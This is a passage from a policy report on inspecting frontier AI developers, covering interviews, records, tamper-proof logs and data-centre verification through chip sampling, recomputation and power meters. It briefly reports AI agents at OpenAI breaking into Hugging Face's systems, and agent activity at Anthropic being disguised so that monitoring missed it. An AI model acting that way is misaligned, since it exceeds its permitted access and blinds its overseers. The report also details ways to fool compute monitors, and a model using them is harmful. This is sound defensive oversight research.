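3. The two sides agree on routes to the relevant rooms and systems. The developer lists its most sensitive areas and how it wants to protect them, and the inspectorate checks that the protections leave enough visible.
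4. On arrival, inspectors show their badges and hand a duty officer the warrant, along with an order to preserve data. The officer immediately suspends deletion on the systems the order names.
5. Inspectors start along the route within 10 minutes. An escort may watch them, explain what they are seeing and object to a request, but may not hold them up. If no escort is available, they go without one.
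6. Before they leave, both sides sign a list of everything the company withheld. It gives the reason for each item, the name of the person who decided, and the other evidence that the company will provide.

Ten minutes is slightly less than it would take to copy a terabyte of weights over a 10-gigabit connection. Staff could still delete a log before inspectors reached it, so the preservation order depends on log fingerprints the developer has already sent to the inspectorate. Even with those fingerprints, inspectors might not be able to recover a deleted log.

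A dishonest developer could program the company-managed laptops to show false records or hide certain jobs. To detect this, inspectors could check a random sample of the records against the fingerprints and compare the laptop's display with an engineer's own screen. The company could also track which files inspectors opened and guess what they suspected, so inspectors should open some irrelevant files as well.

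An automated system could protect secrets by giving inspectors only simple answers, but they would also need to see at least some of the logs behind those answers. Boyer and colleagues considered a version of this system for enrichment plants, in which the IAEA would receive a daily green, yellow, orange or red light instead of detailed measurements. They warned that inspectors would then lack the data to confirm that the instruments had worked properly. A green light from software that an AI developer controlled would be even weaker evidence.

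The signed list would make it harder to abuse confidentiality. The IAEA treats a restriction on its right of access as a possible "anomaly", a sign that something may be wrong. An AI inspectorate could take a similar view of a company that withheld far more than its competitors or offered no other evidence. If the two sides disagreed about an item, they could seal it until a judge decided. Refusing to let inspectors in at all would need separate penalties.

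### What the procedure would and would not protect

Companies would worry most about trade secrets. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a treaty with challenge inspections and continuing physical access to chips in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and they accepted that verification could leak sensitive information. The entry procedure would stop inspectors from carrying files away, but they could still remember what they had read, and a useful training technique may take only a sentence to describe.

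Inspection rules would also have to protect the secrets that inspectors see. The Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to maintain a strict system for protecting commercial secrets, which its Board reviews periodically. An AI law could add criminal penalties for leaks and bar inspectors from working for a developer for, say, two years after they leave. A single inspector could read the most sensitive code in a closed room and tell the others only whether it matched the declaration. Some risk would remain, especially with foreign inspectors, whose governments might want the secrets.

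Unannounced entry could also create a security weakness. A spy might impersonate an inspector, bribe a real one or break into the accounts that the company keeps ready for inspectors. Checking badges in advance and requiring two people to activate each account would make these attacks much harder. Inspectors could also run all their tests on the model without taking a copy of the weights.

The procedure would do less to protect the inspectorate's own files. Its route maps and lists of sensitive systems would show an attacker the best targets at every major developer. The inspectorate should keep each developer's maps at that developer's site and let inspectors read them when they arrive. If the inspectorate's security were worse than the companies', their objection would be strong.

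Interrupted training runs are a smaller problem. If a chip costs $2 an hour to run, pausing 100,000 of them costs $200,000 an hour. But inspectors can read logs and walk through an office while the chips keep running, so the law could forbid them to stop a run just to inspect it.

The preservation order could still cause trouble, because engineers routinely delete old checkpoints to save space. A checkpoint that lets a run resume stores the training software's working values as well as the model's parameters, and might take up about 14 bytes per parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters, hourly checkpoints would fill about 1,000 terabytes in three days. A company training such a model can afford to store that much for a few days, after which the inspectorate could let routine deletion resume.

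Under the procedure, a developer would still have to pay to be ready at short notice. Inspectors might come at night or on a Sunday, so somebody would always have to be on site to receive the order and suspend deletion. Filling one such post around the clock takes about five full-time employees, allowing for holidays. A developer with four sites would need 20 employees, who would cost $6 million a year at $300,000 each.

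Six million dollars would be about 1.8% of yearly AI spending for a company that spent just enough to count as "large" under the FRONTIER Act, and about 0.2% for one just above the "very large" threshold. Training security guards who already work nights would reduce the cost, but it would still take up a larger share of smaller developers' spending. An inspectorate could let smaller developers use an on-call officer to suspend deletion remotely, if the officer reliably answered within a few minutes in tests.

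## Interviewing staff and reading records

Inspectors have to question people and read records to find out what happened before they arrived. People forget things, lie or worry about their jobs, and record keepers can leave things out, so inspectors check what people tell them against the records.

### How detention inspectors check an account

When a CPT delegation reaches a prison, it asks the officer in charge a few general questions, such as how many people the prison holds. According to Kriebaum, it then often splits up, with one group inspecting the cells while another reads the custody records. Each group includes a doctor where possible. A visit to an institution with 400 or more detainees takes one and a half to two days on average.

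The delegation asks for a list of everyone in the building and chooses whom to approach. It asks detainees, out of the officers' hearing and preferably out of their sight, whether they are willing to talk, so that an officer cannot refuse on a detainee's behalf. If staff claim that a detainee is too drunk to be interviewed, the delegation checks for itself. A senior officer may escort the delegation around the building but may not sit in on an interview. The delegation takes notes and does not use tape recorders.

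Inspectors also ask detainees how previous institutions treated them. A prisoner may be afraid to criticise guards he will see that evening but willing to describe the police station he left last month. For the same reason, an AI inspectorate should talk to former employees and to people who have recently changed teams.

If a prisoner says officers beat him on Tuesday night, a doctor on the delegation can examine his injuries, and the medical file may show whether a nurse noted them at the time. The custody register shows where he was that night, and his cellmates may have heard something. The CPT's *Frequently asked questions* lists medical examinations, records and witnesses among the ways the committee tests such allegations. Even when the evidence is strong, the committee reports them to the government only as allegations.

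Registers can also show that officials prepared for a visit. If a usually busy police station is empty when inspectors arrive, its register may show that officers transferred all the detainees the day before. The CPT treats such transfers as a breach of the duty to cooperate.

Guards, doctors and managers are also useful witnesses, and the CPT's *Privacy notice* lists them among the people the committee interviews in confidence. NPM teams work in much the same way but can more easily return to check what they were told.

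The CPT complained in its report on 2025 that some governments answer its findings of police violence by reciting the laws that forbid it. An AI developer could similarly respond to a finding by pointing to its published safety framework, so inspectors need evidence of what staff actually did.

### Reprisals

After inspectors leave, prisoners remain with the guards they may have accused. In late 2012, a CPT delegation in Ukraine met a prisoner it had interviewed on an earlier visit. He said that after that visit he had suffered severe beatings, during which he had to shout to other inmates that he would never again complain to the CPT. In March 2013, the committee opened the procedure that allows it to make a public statement about the problem.

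Other reprisals are harder to prove. The CPT has found officials using solitary confinement on invented grounds, moving people to worse cells and withdrawing support for early release. Some officials pressured relatives, or colleagues they suspected of talking. The committee saw the greatest risk of reprisals where ill-treatment was most common, so inspectors should not take a lack of complaints as evidence that a place is well run.

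The CPT wants states to forbid prison staff from recording the names of the people it interviews. It also recommends moving people at risk to another prison, if they agree, and creating specific criminal offences. France created such offences in 2014, with fines and prison terms for threatening or punishing people who talk to its NPM.

The UN's *Policy of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture* (2016) makes one member of each delegation responsible for dealing with reprisals. The delegation can return to a prison, ask the national preventive mechanism (NPM) to check on people there, or suspend its visit to the country. These measures still depend heavily on the government. The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) acknowledged that monitoring bodies may be "fighting a losing battle" if the authorities are not committed to stopping reprisals.

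An AI developer could retaliate against an engineer who spoke to inspectors by dismissing her, giving her a poor performance review or leaving her out of the next important project. Such decisions are easy to disguise as ordinary management. The inspectorate should therefore contact every interviewee again after, say, three and twelve months, and compare their pay and promotions with those of similar colleagues.

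### What documents and interviews revealed in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. IAEA inspectors handled the nuclear work with help from a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). David Kay, who led several of the nuclear teams, described the early interviews in an oral history recorded for the United Nations in 2000. He said most of the Iraqi scientists spoke excellent English, and that they got caught up in technical conversations and occasionally let important information slip.

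After a major slip on Kay's second mission, Iraq began insisting that its scientists speak only Arabic and that Iraqis do the translating. That gave the scientists time to think and gave officials control over what the inspectors heard. Kay also stressed that his teams needed people who understood nuclear weapons, which few IAEA staff did. Similarly, an AI inspector who has never trained a model would struggle to notice when an engineer let something slip.

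On 23 September 1991, Kay's team searched a building in Baghdad without warning and found documents about the weapons programme. Stars and Stripes (1991) reported that Iraqi soldiers took the papers back and held the inspectors for more than 12 hours. The team then found a second set of documents elsewhere and refused to give them up. Iraq would not let the 44 inspectors leave with the papers, so they spent four days in the car park. Iraq's UN ambassador demanded the documents and the team's videotapes, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991), and Iraq accused Kay of espionage. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that Iraq finally let the team leave with the documents.

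The papers included a progress report on weapons work at al-Atheer, a site that Iraq had presented as an ordinary materials plant. The IAEA later supervised the destruction of the site's main buildings. Iraqi officials could not easily explain the report away, because their own staff had written it for each other before any inspector arrived. But the inspectors kept the report only because they refused for four days to hand it over, with the Security Council's support. A right to read documents is much weaker without a right to keep copies.

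UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002 under Security Council Resolution 1441. The resolution gave them the right to interview anyone in private, inside Iraq or abroad, and to help interviewees leave the country with their families. In January 2003, Hans Blix, who led the new UN inspection commission, reported that all 11 people it had asked for private interviews in Baghdad had insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on meeting at the Iraqi government's monitoring office. At first, scientists whom the IAEA approached wanted to tape their interviews and keep the tapes.

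By 7 March, Blix's commission had asked 38 people for private interviews, and 10 had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week. Blix had described the first few interviews as informative, but he doubted that anyone inside Iraq could speak free from pressure, so he planned to request interviews abroad. The inspectors left on 18 March, just before the American-led invasion, without having held any interviews outside Iraq.

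Many people took the refusals as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. After the war, American-led investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons programme, so it is likely that many of the scientists who had denied their existence were telling the truth. Blix had suggested that the scientists may have been cautious for another reason, because they wanted proof that they had not told the inspectors anything forbidden. An engineer at an AI developer might ask for a company lawyer for the same reason, and inspectors should not treat the request as evidence against the company.

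### Dawn raids on companies

The closest corporate precedent for reading records is the dawn raid, an unannounced inspection in which European Commission officials search a company's offices for evidence of price-fixing or other breaches of competition law. Unlike preventive visits, dawn raids require reasonable grounds for suspicion. Under Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003, officials may enter the premises, examine records in any form, copy them and ask staff to explain them. They may also seal rooms and files, normally for up to 72 hours. A company that obstructs them risks a fine of up to 1% of its yearly turnover.

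The European Commission's inspectors bring their own forensic software, copy data onto their own machines and search it for relevant names and terms. They can tell the company to block an employee's email account so that nobody can delete anything. If they don't finish in time, they can take a copy to Brussels in a sealed envelope and open it there with the company's lawyers present. The EU's Court of Justice upheld this practice in 2020, in a case brought by the cable maker Nexans. An AI inspectorate would do better to leave the sealed copy in a locked room at the developer's office, because the developer's records could help a thief or a competitor.

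Companies have obstructed dawn raids in several ways. In May 2006, European Commission officials left documents overnight in a sealed room at the energy company E.ON Energie in Munich. The next morning, the seal showed the word "VOID", which appears when someone peels it off. E.ON suggested that a cleaning product might have caused this, but the Commission fined it €38 million. The Commission also fined the energy company EPH €2.5 million because staff unblocked one email account and diverted incoming messages from others during a 2009 raid in Prague.

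In 2023, a senior employee of International Flavors & Fragrances learned of a raid and deleted WhatsApp messages to a competitor. The European Commission's forensic staff noticed the deletion and recovered the messages with the company's help. The Commission halved the fine because the company cooperated, bringing it to €15.9 million, about 0.15% of the company's turnover. Without the recovered messages, nobody would have known how serious the deletion was, so a developer with something much worse to hide might decide that destroying the evidence was worth a fine of that size.

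The Commission's guidance for dawn raids covers cloud storage and any private phones that staff use for work. Companies can still dispute demands for data stored abroad. In 2024, Commission officials used similar powers under a law on foreign subsidies to inspect the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded employees' mailboxes held on servers in China. Nuctech argued that complying might break Chinese law, but the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand, and an appeal against the refusal failed in 2025. An American AI developer with a European office could face a similar demand under a law that grants the same powers, at least for files that the office's staff could open.

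Legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers confidential, limits what officials may read. In EU competition cases, it covers communications about the company's defence with independent lawyers qualified in Europe, but not advice from the company's in-house lawyers. If the company and officials disagree about whether a document is privileged, officials can seal a copy until the dispute is settled. American law protects many communications with in-house lawyers, so an inspectorate in California could expect more such disputes.

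Dawn raids are a weaker precedent for interviews. Officials can question employees on the spot, but the company's lawyers usually listen, and the company can later correct an employee's answers if the employee had no authority to speak for it. The torture-prevention bodies are the better model for private conversations.

### Whom to interview and what to read

An AI inspectorate should choose its interviewees by what they are likely to know. The table pairs the main records with people who can explain them.

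| Record | What it can show | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Compute allocation | Which projects used how many chips, and when | Staff who manage the chips; finance staff |
| Training configurations | The data, settings and rewards used in a training run | Engineers who set up and started the run |
| Incident logs | What went wrong, who noticed and how they responded | Engineers on call; security staff |
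| Deployment decisions | Who approved a model's use, and on what evidence | Safety testers, then the managers who approved it |
| Internal messages | What staff knew or feared at the time | Senders and recipients, separately |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, considered interviews as one of six ways to check compliance with a treaty. They noted that interviews are fairly simple, have strong precedents and need no new hardware. Large AI projects involve hundreds of people, some of whom may contradict each other or reveal a violation by accident. Interviews could also expose attempts to tamper with technical monitoring, because people would have to carry them out.

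However, Baker and colleagues warned that the value of interviews depends on how well the people involved can lie. A company or state could restrict a violation to a small, loyal and closely watched group. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people may know what is happening. Interviewees might also reveal trade secrets, so Baker and colleagues suggested agreeing on a narrow range of questions beforehand. They mentioned better lie detectors as a theoretical possibility but did not recommend developing them, because people could abuse the technology.

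Scher and Thiergart (2024) were more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judging that interviews and whistleblower programmes were likely to be effective. Neither report includes a test of interviews at a real company. Carver and Handley's finding that interviews are associated with less torture is encouraging, but prisoners are describing what happened to them, whereas AI engineers may have to incriminate themselves or their friends.

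A simple calculation shows how records could make interviews more useful. Suppose that *m* people know about a violation, inspectors interview *n* out of *N* staff at random, and each person who knows has a probability *r* of revealing it if interviewed. If these chances are independent, the probability that inspectors learn of the violation is roughly

P = 1 − (1 − *rn*/*N*)^*m*

According to Baker and colleagues, OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4. If 20 of them knew about a violation and each had a 20% chance of revealing it when interviewed, 30 random interviews would have a 34% chance of uncovering it. If inspectors used compute records to identify a team of 40 that included all 20, the same number of interviews would have a 96% chance. But if only five carefully chosen people on that team knew, and each had a 2% chance of talking, the probability would fall to 7%.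 Interviews are therefore much more likely to uncover a violation that many people know about than one confined to a small conspiracy.

Baker and colleagues also proposed a way for inspectors to question employees without learning many secrets. An engineer would use a supervised computer to privately read the company's declaration about her work, then tell the inspectors whether it was accurate, so they would not have to see it themselves. A company that had lied would have to show the lie to people who knew the truth, or hide those people from the inspectors. To make hiding people harder, inspectors could compare the staff list with research papers, social media profiles and badge records.

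Records pose a different problem because there are so many of them. In July and August 2026, the research groups METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate how its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million entries on a message board the agents had used. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, report that the planned two days on site became six, and that using AI to help with the analysis cost about $400,000. The AI agents used for much of that analysis were often unreliable.

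An inspectorate would not have the resources to do this on every visit. It should begin with the compute allocation records, which are comparatively short, and use them to decide which transcripts and messages to request. Inspectors should also read a few files chosen at random from those the records gave them no reason to suspect.

### Checking one claim

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators compare a developer's documents with its computer systems and the accounts of its staff. In an invented example, a developer declares that employees first used a new model for their own work on 10 June, the day after a manager approved it on the basis of completed safety tests. Inspectors arrive unannounced on 1 July.

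The inspectors start with the documents. The approval is dated 9 June, and the inspectorate received its digital fingerprint that day, so nobody wrote it later. The test report is complete. According to these records, the company did everything it said it would do.

The compute logs, however, show that from 27 May, 400 chips were running the model under the label "evaluation". Automated tests usually come from a few accounts at all hours, but these requests came from 160 employees' accounts, mostly during the working day. Inspectors should verify such labels. At Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could make an AI agent's activity appear to come from another source, so that the company's monitoring missed it.

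That afternoon, several inspectors hold private interviews at the same time, which gives staff little chance to compare answers. They speak to 12 of the 160 employees, two safety testers, and the engineer who assigned the chips. Without mentioning any dates, they ask each of the 12 to describe the first task they used the model for. Nine describe writing ordinary product code, and several link it to a project that finished on 5 June. The engineer says that a manager told her to use the "evaluation" label.

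The company replies that all 160 employees were helping to test the model. So the inspectors check the test plan, which lists 25 testers, and the code repository, which contains product code that the model wrote in the first week of June. These records make the company's explanation hard to believe.

The inspectors would have cleared the company if they had read only the documents. They could not have ruled out a large test from the logs. Employees could easily misremember a date by two weeks, but the inspectors could check their memories against the 5 June deadline and the code repository.

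### Confidentiality agreements, lawyers and lawsuits

AI developers usually require staff to sign non-disclosure agreements. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had also asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise.

A law on inspections should make any agreement that restricts what staff can say unenforceable against someone who talks to an inspector, and should require companies to tell their staff so. American financial regulation has a precedent. In 2015, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without permission from the company's lawyers. The regulator did not know of anyone the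 warning had silenced, but it considered the wording enough to discourage people from speaking.

Company lawyers can have a similar effect just by being in the room. Their duty is to the company, so an employee must assume that her manager will learn what she says. The American workplace safety law in the *Barlow's* case gives inspectors the right to question employees privately. In practice, employers' lawyers can usually attend interviews with managers, whose statements may bind the company, but not with ordinary workers. An AI inspectorate could follow the same rule. Any employee who wanted legal advice could choose an independent lawyer, and the inspectorate would pay the fees from a fund financed by all developers.

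Whistleblower laws already protect some of these people. California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but only if their job involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. The engineer who assigned chips in the invented case might have to rely on the state's general protection for workers who report illegal activity. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers contractors and former employees. Under the directive, if someone suffers after making a report, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason.

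Someone who only answers an inspector's question may not count as a whistleblower, so an AI law should protect everyone who speaks to inspectors, as the UN protocol does for detention visits. Baker and colleagues suggested that inspectors could interview many people for the same length of time, to conceal who said something important. They also proposed that companies regularly send staff to a nearby office that the inspectorate controls, because employees may reasonably suspect that their employer can watch or record them at work.

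Even with these protections, some employees will censor themselves. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may move sensitive discussions to places where evaluators cannot see them. Companies can encourage this, as Google did. The federal judge who ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search also criticised it for training employees to avoid creating evidence. Staff had copied lawyers into ordinary emails so that the company could claim privilege, and Google deleted many internal chats after 24 hours by default.

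An AI law could require developers to keep work messages for a fixed period and forbid staff to discuss model safety on apps that delete messages. But if inspectors read everything, engineers might stop writing down their doubts, and colleagues who could have fixed a problem would never hear of it. Inspectors should request messages only from named channels and dates, once they have a specific question from a log or an interview. They would miss some evidence this way, but staff could keep arguing with each other in writing.

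Companies also worry about lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues note that courts may order the disclosure of incident reports and board minutes once a developer has shared them with evaluators. In the United States, a company that gives a privileged document to the government usually can't claim the privilege against anyone else afterward. Congress made an exception for banks, which can show such documents to their supervisors and keep the privilege. It also barred people who sue after a plane crash from using the federal accident investigators' reports as evidence.

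An AI law could copy both rules. People harmed by a model could still demand the developer's own logs and question its staff in court, so they would lose only the inspectors' conclusions. That loss seems reasonable in exchange for more candid interviews.

### A copy that the company cannot alter

Digital fingerprints cannot restore a deleted log. The developer should therefore send a copy of its most important records to a separate store as soon as its computers create them. The store's software would prevent anyone from changing or deleting records until a fixed period had passed. American securities rules already require brokers to keep many records either in this form or with a full history of changes.

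An independent company could run the store. The developer would encrypt each record before sending it, so a thief could not read it. Decrypting a record would require two keys, one held by the developer and the other by the inspectorate. The developer could still refuse to use its key, but everyone would know it had refused, whereas it might pass off a deletion as an accident.

The cost would be small. Keeping 1,000 terabytes for 90 days would cost about $60,000 at $20 per terabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage. The store should hold compute allocation records, approvals, incident logs and records of who had access to which model. It should not hold model weights. Training configurations contain some of the developer's most valuable secrets, so they could stay on its premises, with only their fingerprints stored outside.

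A developer could still send the store false records or leave out a job. In the hypothetical case, the "evaluation" label would have been just as misleading in a permanent copy. But the developer would have to make up its story before it knew what inspectors would ask, and could not change it after hearing what its employees had told inspectors.

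## Inspecting data centres and training runs

A tamper-proof job log still contains only what the developer's software wrote in it. To check whether the log matches what the chips did, inspectors have to visit the data centre, though they can't see the computation by looking at the machines.

### What a visitor can see

An inspector can count the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers, and open some of them to count the chips and read their serial numbers. The inspector can also estimate how much computing the building can support from its power supply and cooling equipment. Researchers use the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, as a unit of computing capacity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s use about 10 megawatts. If a company declares 10,000 H100s at a site that draws 20 megawatts, inspectors should ask what is using the rest of the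 power.

Inspectors can also learn from the network cables. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange large amounts of data. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, needs much less traffic between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggested using this difference to prevent secret training. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry answers out, but the group couldn't take part efficiently in a larger training run. Inspectors could check this setup by following the cables.

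None of this shows whether the chips are running the declared job or a forbidden one.

### Checking a declared run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for governments to check how a company had trained a model without seeing its data or its weights. (Chinchilla was a 2022 language model.) The method works as follows:

1. Governments keep a register of who owns each AI chip, starting at the factory.
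2. The developer keeps a "training transcript" of each run, which consists of the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and regular checkpoints. It gives the inspectorate only digital fingerprints of these.
3. At random moments, a chip's built-in software pauses its work, copies the portion of the weights in its memory, and stores a fingerprint of the copy. If the developer knew the timing, it could swap in fake weights just before.
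4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the register. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. A developer that wants to keep inspectors out of its data centre can send the chips to a neutral site.
5. The developer produces the transcript that led to each fingerprint. On disconnected computers that both sides trust, a program loads one checkpoint, repeats a short stretch of training and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

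Suppose a developer declares a 30-day run on approved data but secretly spends one week of the run training the model to carry out cyberattacks. A snapshot from that week or later would contain weights that the declared data could not have produced.

Step 5 covers only short stretches because repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original. Even a correct repetition gives slightly different weights, because of small variations in the hardware. The program therefore accepts a stretch if ‖W − W′‖ < ε, where W is the developer's saved checkpoint, W′ is the recomputed one, and ε is the largest difference that such variations could plausibly cause.

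Shavit left unsolved the hardest part, which is stopping a developer from constructing a false transcript that leads to the same weights. Nobody had a proven way to do this, and researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the recomputation test. Some precautions would make forgery harder. The developer could commit to its data and settings before the run, when it does not yet know which weights the chips will record. It could also be required to start every run from random numbers that inspectors can reproduce, so that it could not pass off one long run as several short ones.

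Many existing chips lacked the security features the scheme needs. Some others would need exemptions because their owners use them for unrelated work, such as climate modelling. The scheme could therefore show only that no forbidden run took place on the monitored chips.

### How many racks to open

Suppose that a company has misdeclared a fraction *f* of its racks, which hold more chips than it reported or ran a different job. If inspectors choose *n* racks at random, the probability that they pick at least one of these is

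P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

| Share of racks misdeclared | Racks needed for 95% detection | Racks needed if a look reveals only half of the falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

The figures in the middle column hold only if a single check of a misdeclared rack always reveals the false declaration. That is realistic for extra chips or a wrong serial number, but not for a false job description, which inspectors can test only by reading logs and repeating some of the computation. If each check succeeds with probability *q*, *qf* replaces *f* in the formula.

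The formula slightly overstates the work at small sites, because inspectors don't open the same rack twice. If five racks out of 100 are misdeclared, inspectors need to open 45 rather than the 59 the formula gives.

The smallest hidden share of chips that inspectors should aim to detect depends on what those chips could do. In a data centre with 1,400 racks of 72 chips each, 1% is 14 racks, or about 1,000 chips. If each chip ran at 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of an H100, together they would perform 10²⁴ operations in under 12 days. One draft treaty would ban any training run larger than that. To be 95% sure of finding at least one of the 14 racks, inspectors would have to open about a fifth of the racks in the building.

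Five teams spending 15 minutes on each rack would need about 15 hours to open 299 racks, and the developer could move a job to a different rack in seconds. To check jobs, inspectors should therefore sample both racks and past hours from the fingerprinted logs.

The same formula applies to recomputation. If a run has 1,000 checkpoints and the developer falsified 5% of the intervals between them, rerunning 59 randomly chosen intervals would give a 95% chance of including a falsified one. This would take about 6% of the computing used in the original run.

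Shavit's calculation also allowed for the possibility that a chip had taken part in a forbidden run without saving a snapshot. The probability that a random chip holds evidence is

*g* = (*H* / *aTC*)(1 − e^(−*λM*))

Here *H* is the permitted number of operations, *a* is the number one chip can perform in a day, *T* is the length of the run in days, and *C* is the number of chips the company owns. *H*/*aTC* is the smallest share of the company's chips that could perform *H* operations in *T* days. The second factor is the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot in an inspection period of *M* days, if it saves *λ* a day on average. With an average of one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day period, this chance is 95%.

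For a company with 100,000 H100s and a limit of about 10²⁵ operations per training run, Shavit found that inspectors would need to sample 771 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run that reached twice the limit. If the limit were 13 times higher, 60 chips a year would be enough.

Shavit assumed a worldwide total of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a limit of 10²⁵ operations per training run. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, covering the whole world would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that there are now 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which would raise the number of inspectors to about 470 on Shavit's other assumptions. Lowering the limit to 10²⁴ would raise it to about 4,700, because smaller runs are harder to find.

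### Monitoring chips from outside

A company that has a chip can eventually defeat the chip's security, and Shavit relied on inspectors to notice the tampering. Many later designs instead put the monitoring equipment outside the chip, where it can also cover chips that companies already own.

One place to put a monitoring device is the data centre's connection to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would fingerprint and timestamp all the traffic there. The developer would later have to show that its declared jobs accounted for that traffic. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines such records with random recomputation, physical monitoring of the building and wiping of the chips' memory.

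Power use is another source of evidence. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program trained to recognise inference and idling flagged anything different. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, even though Kimpson disguised some of it in five ways, such as alternating it with inference. In a continuous test, the program caught all 188 hidden episodes, half of them within three seconds.

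The program depended on a recording that contained only the declared work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the program completely missed one kind of disguised training. It still recognised undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with an ordinary training job would have thought it was working. Inspectors should control the software while they make the recording, and repeat the recording on later unannounced visits.

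False alarms are also a problem at scale. Kimpson's program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If that rate held for each of 100,000 chips, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could put probes on a random sample of chips, or respond only when many chips in the same area raised alarms together, since a large training run would use thousands of them.

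A single meter for the whole building would be cheaper. Chips in a large training run alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls rhythmically. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated using a meter to detect this rhythm. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false alarm rate.

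The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, varying the work this much also meant that training needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. The results are encouraging, but the power data came from a model rather than a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the meter.

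Working out how much computing took place is harder. The energy needed for one operation depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the developer controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used measurements of A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and concluded that power use alone puts only a weak limit on hidden work. The limit became much tighter if inspectors could also rerun the declared work and measure the energy it needed.

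### Proposals for international inspection

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Seven included inspectors on site, and six included challenge inspections of suspected violations, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations by itself:

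- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. An inspectorate that started soon would therefore have to rely heavily on interviews, even though they work poorly against small conspiracies.

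Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveyed many of the same methods and thought most needed years of research. But they argued that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, chips cannot yet securely report their own location, but inspectors could count them and install cameras to make sure nobody removes them.

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would make the most use of inspectors. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and required approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would ban training another model on that scale.

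Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Running at full speed, that many chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the higher one. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities, and challenge inspections would help to find chips elsewhere. If inspectors could not verify what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, which an inspector can already check reliably with a power meter.

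*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described a more gradual route. National regulators would begin with reports on how data centres were using their chips and later add inspections. An international agency would start by testing models and begin trial inspections of data centres only in its fifth phase.

| Method | What it still needs |
|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Only permission to enter |
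| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Legal protection for staff |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing equipment |
| Power sensors | Tests in real data centres and tamper-proof enclosures |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | Suitable devices and ways to analyse the data |
| Partial recomputation | Computers that both sides trust and better tests for forged records |
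| Logging inside the chips | More secure chips, and possibly replacement of old ones |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection, including surprise visits, as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a framework for AI audits whose highest level includes short-notice inspections and is not yet feasible. The two judgements are compatible because that level also requires destructive hardware tests and continuous monitoring able to detect active deception, and inspectors could start counting chips long before all of that is feasible.

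### Chips that nobody declared

All these checks apply to data centres that inspectors know about. A developer could comply perfectly there and train a forbidden model somewhere else.

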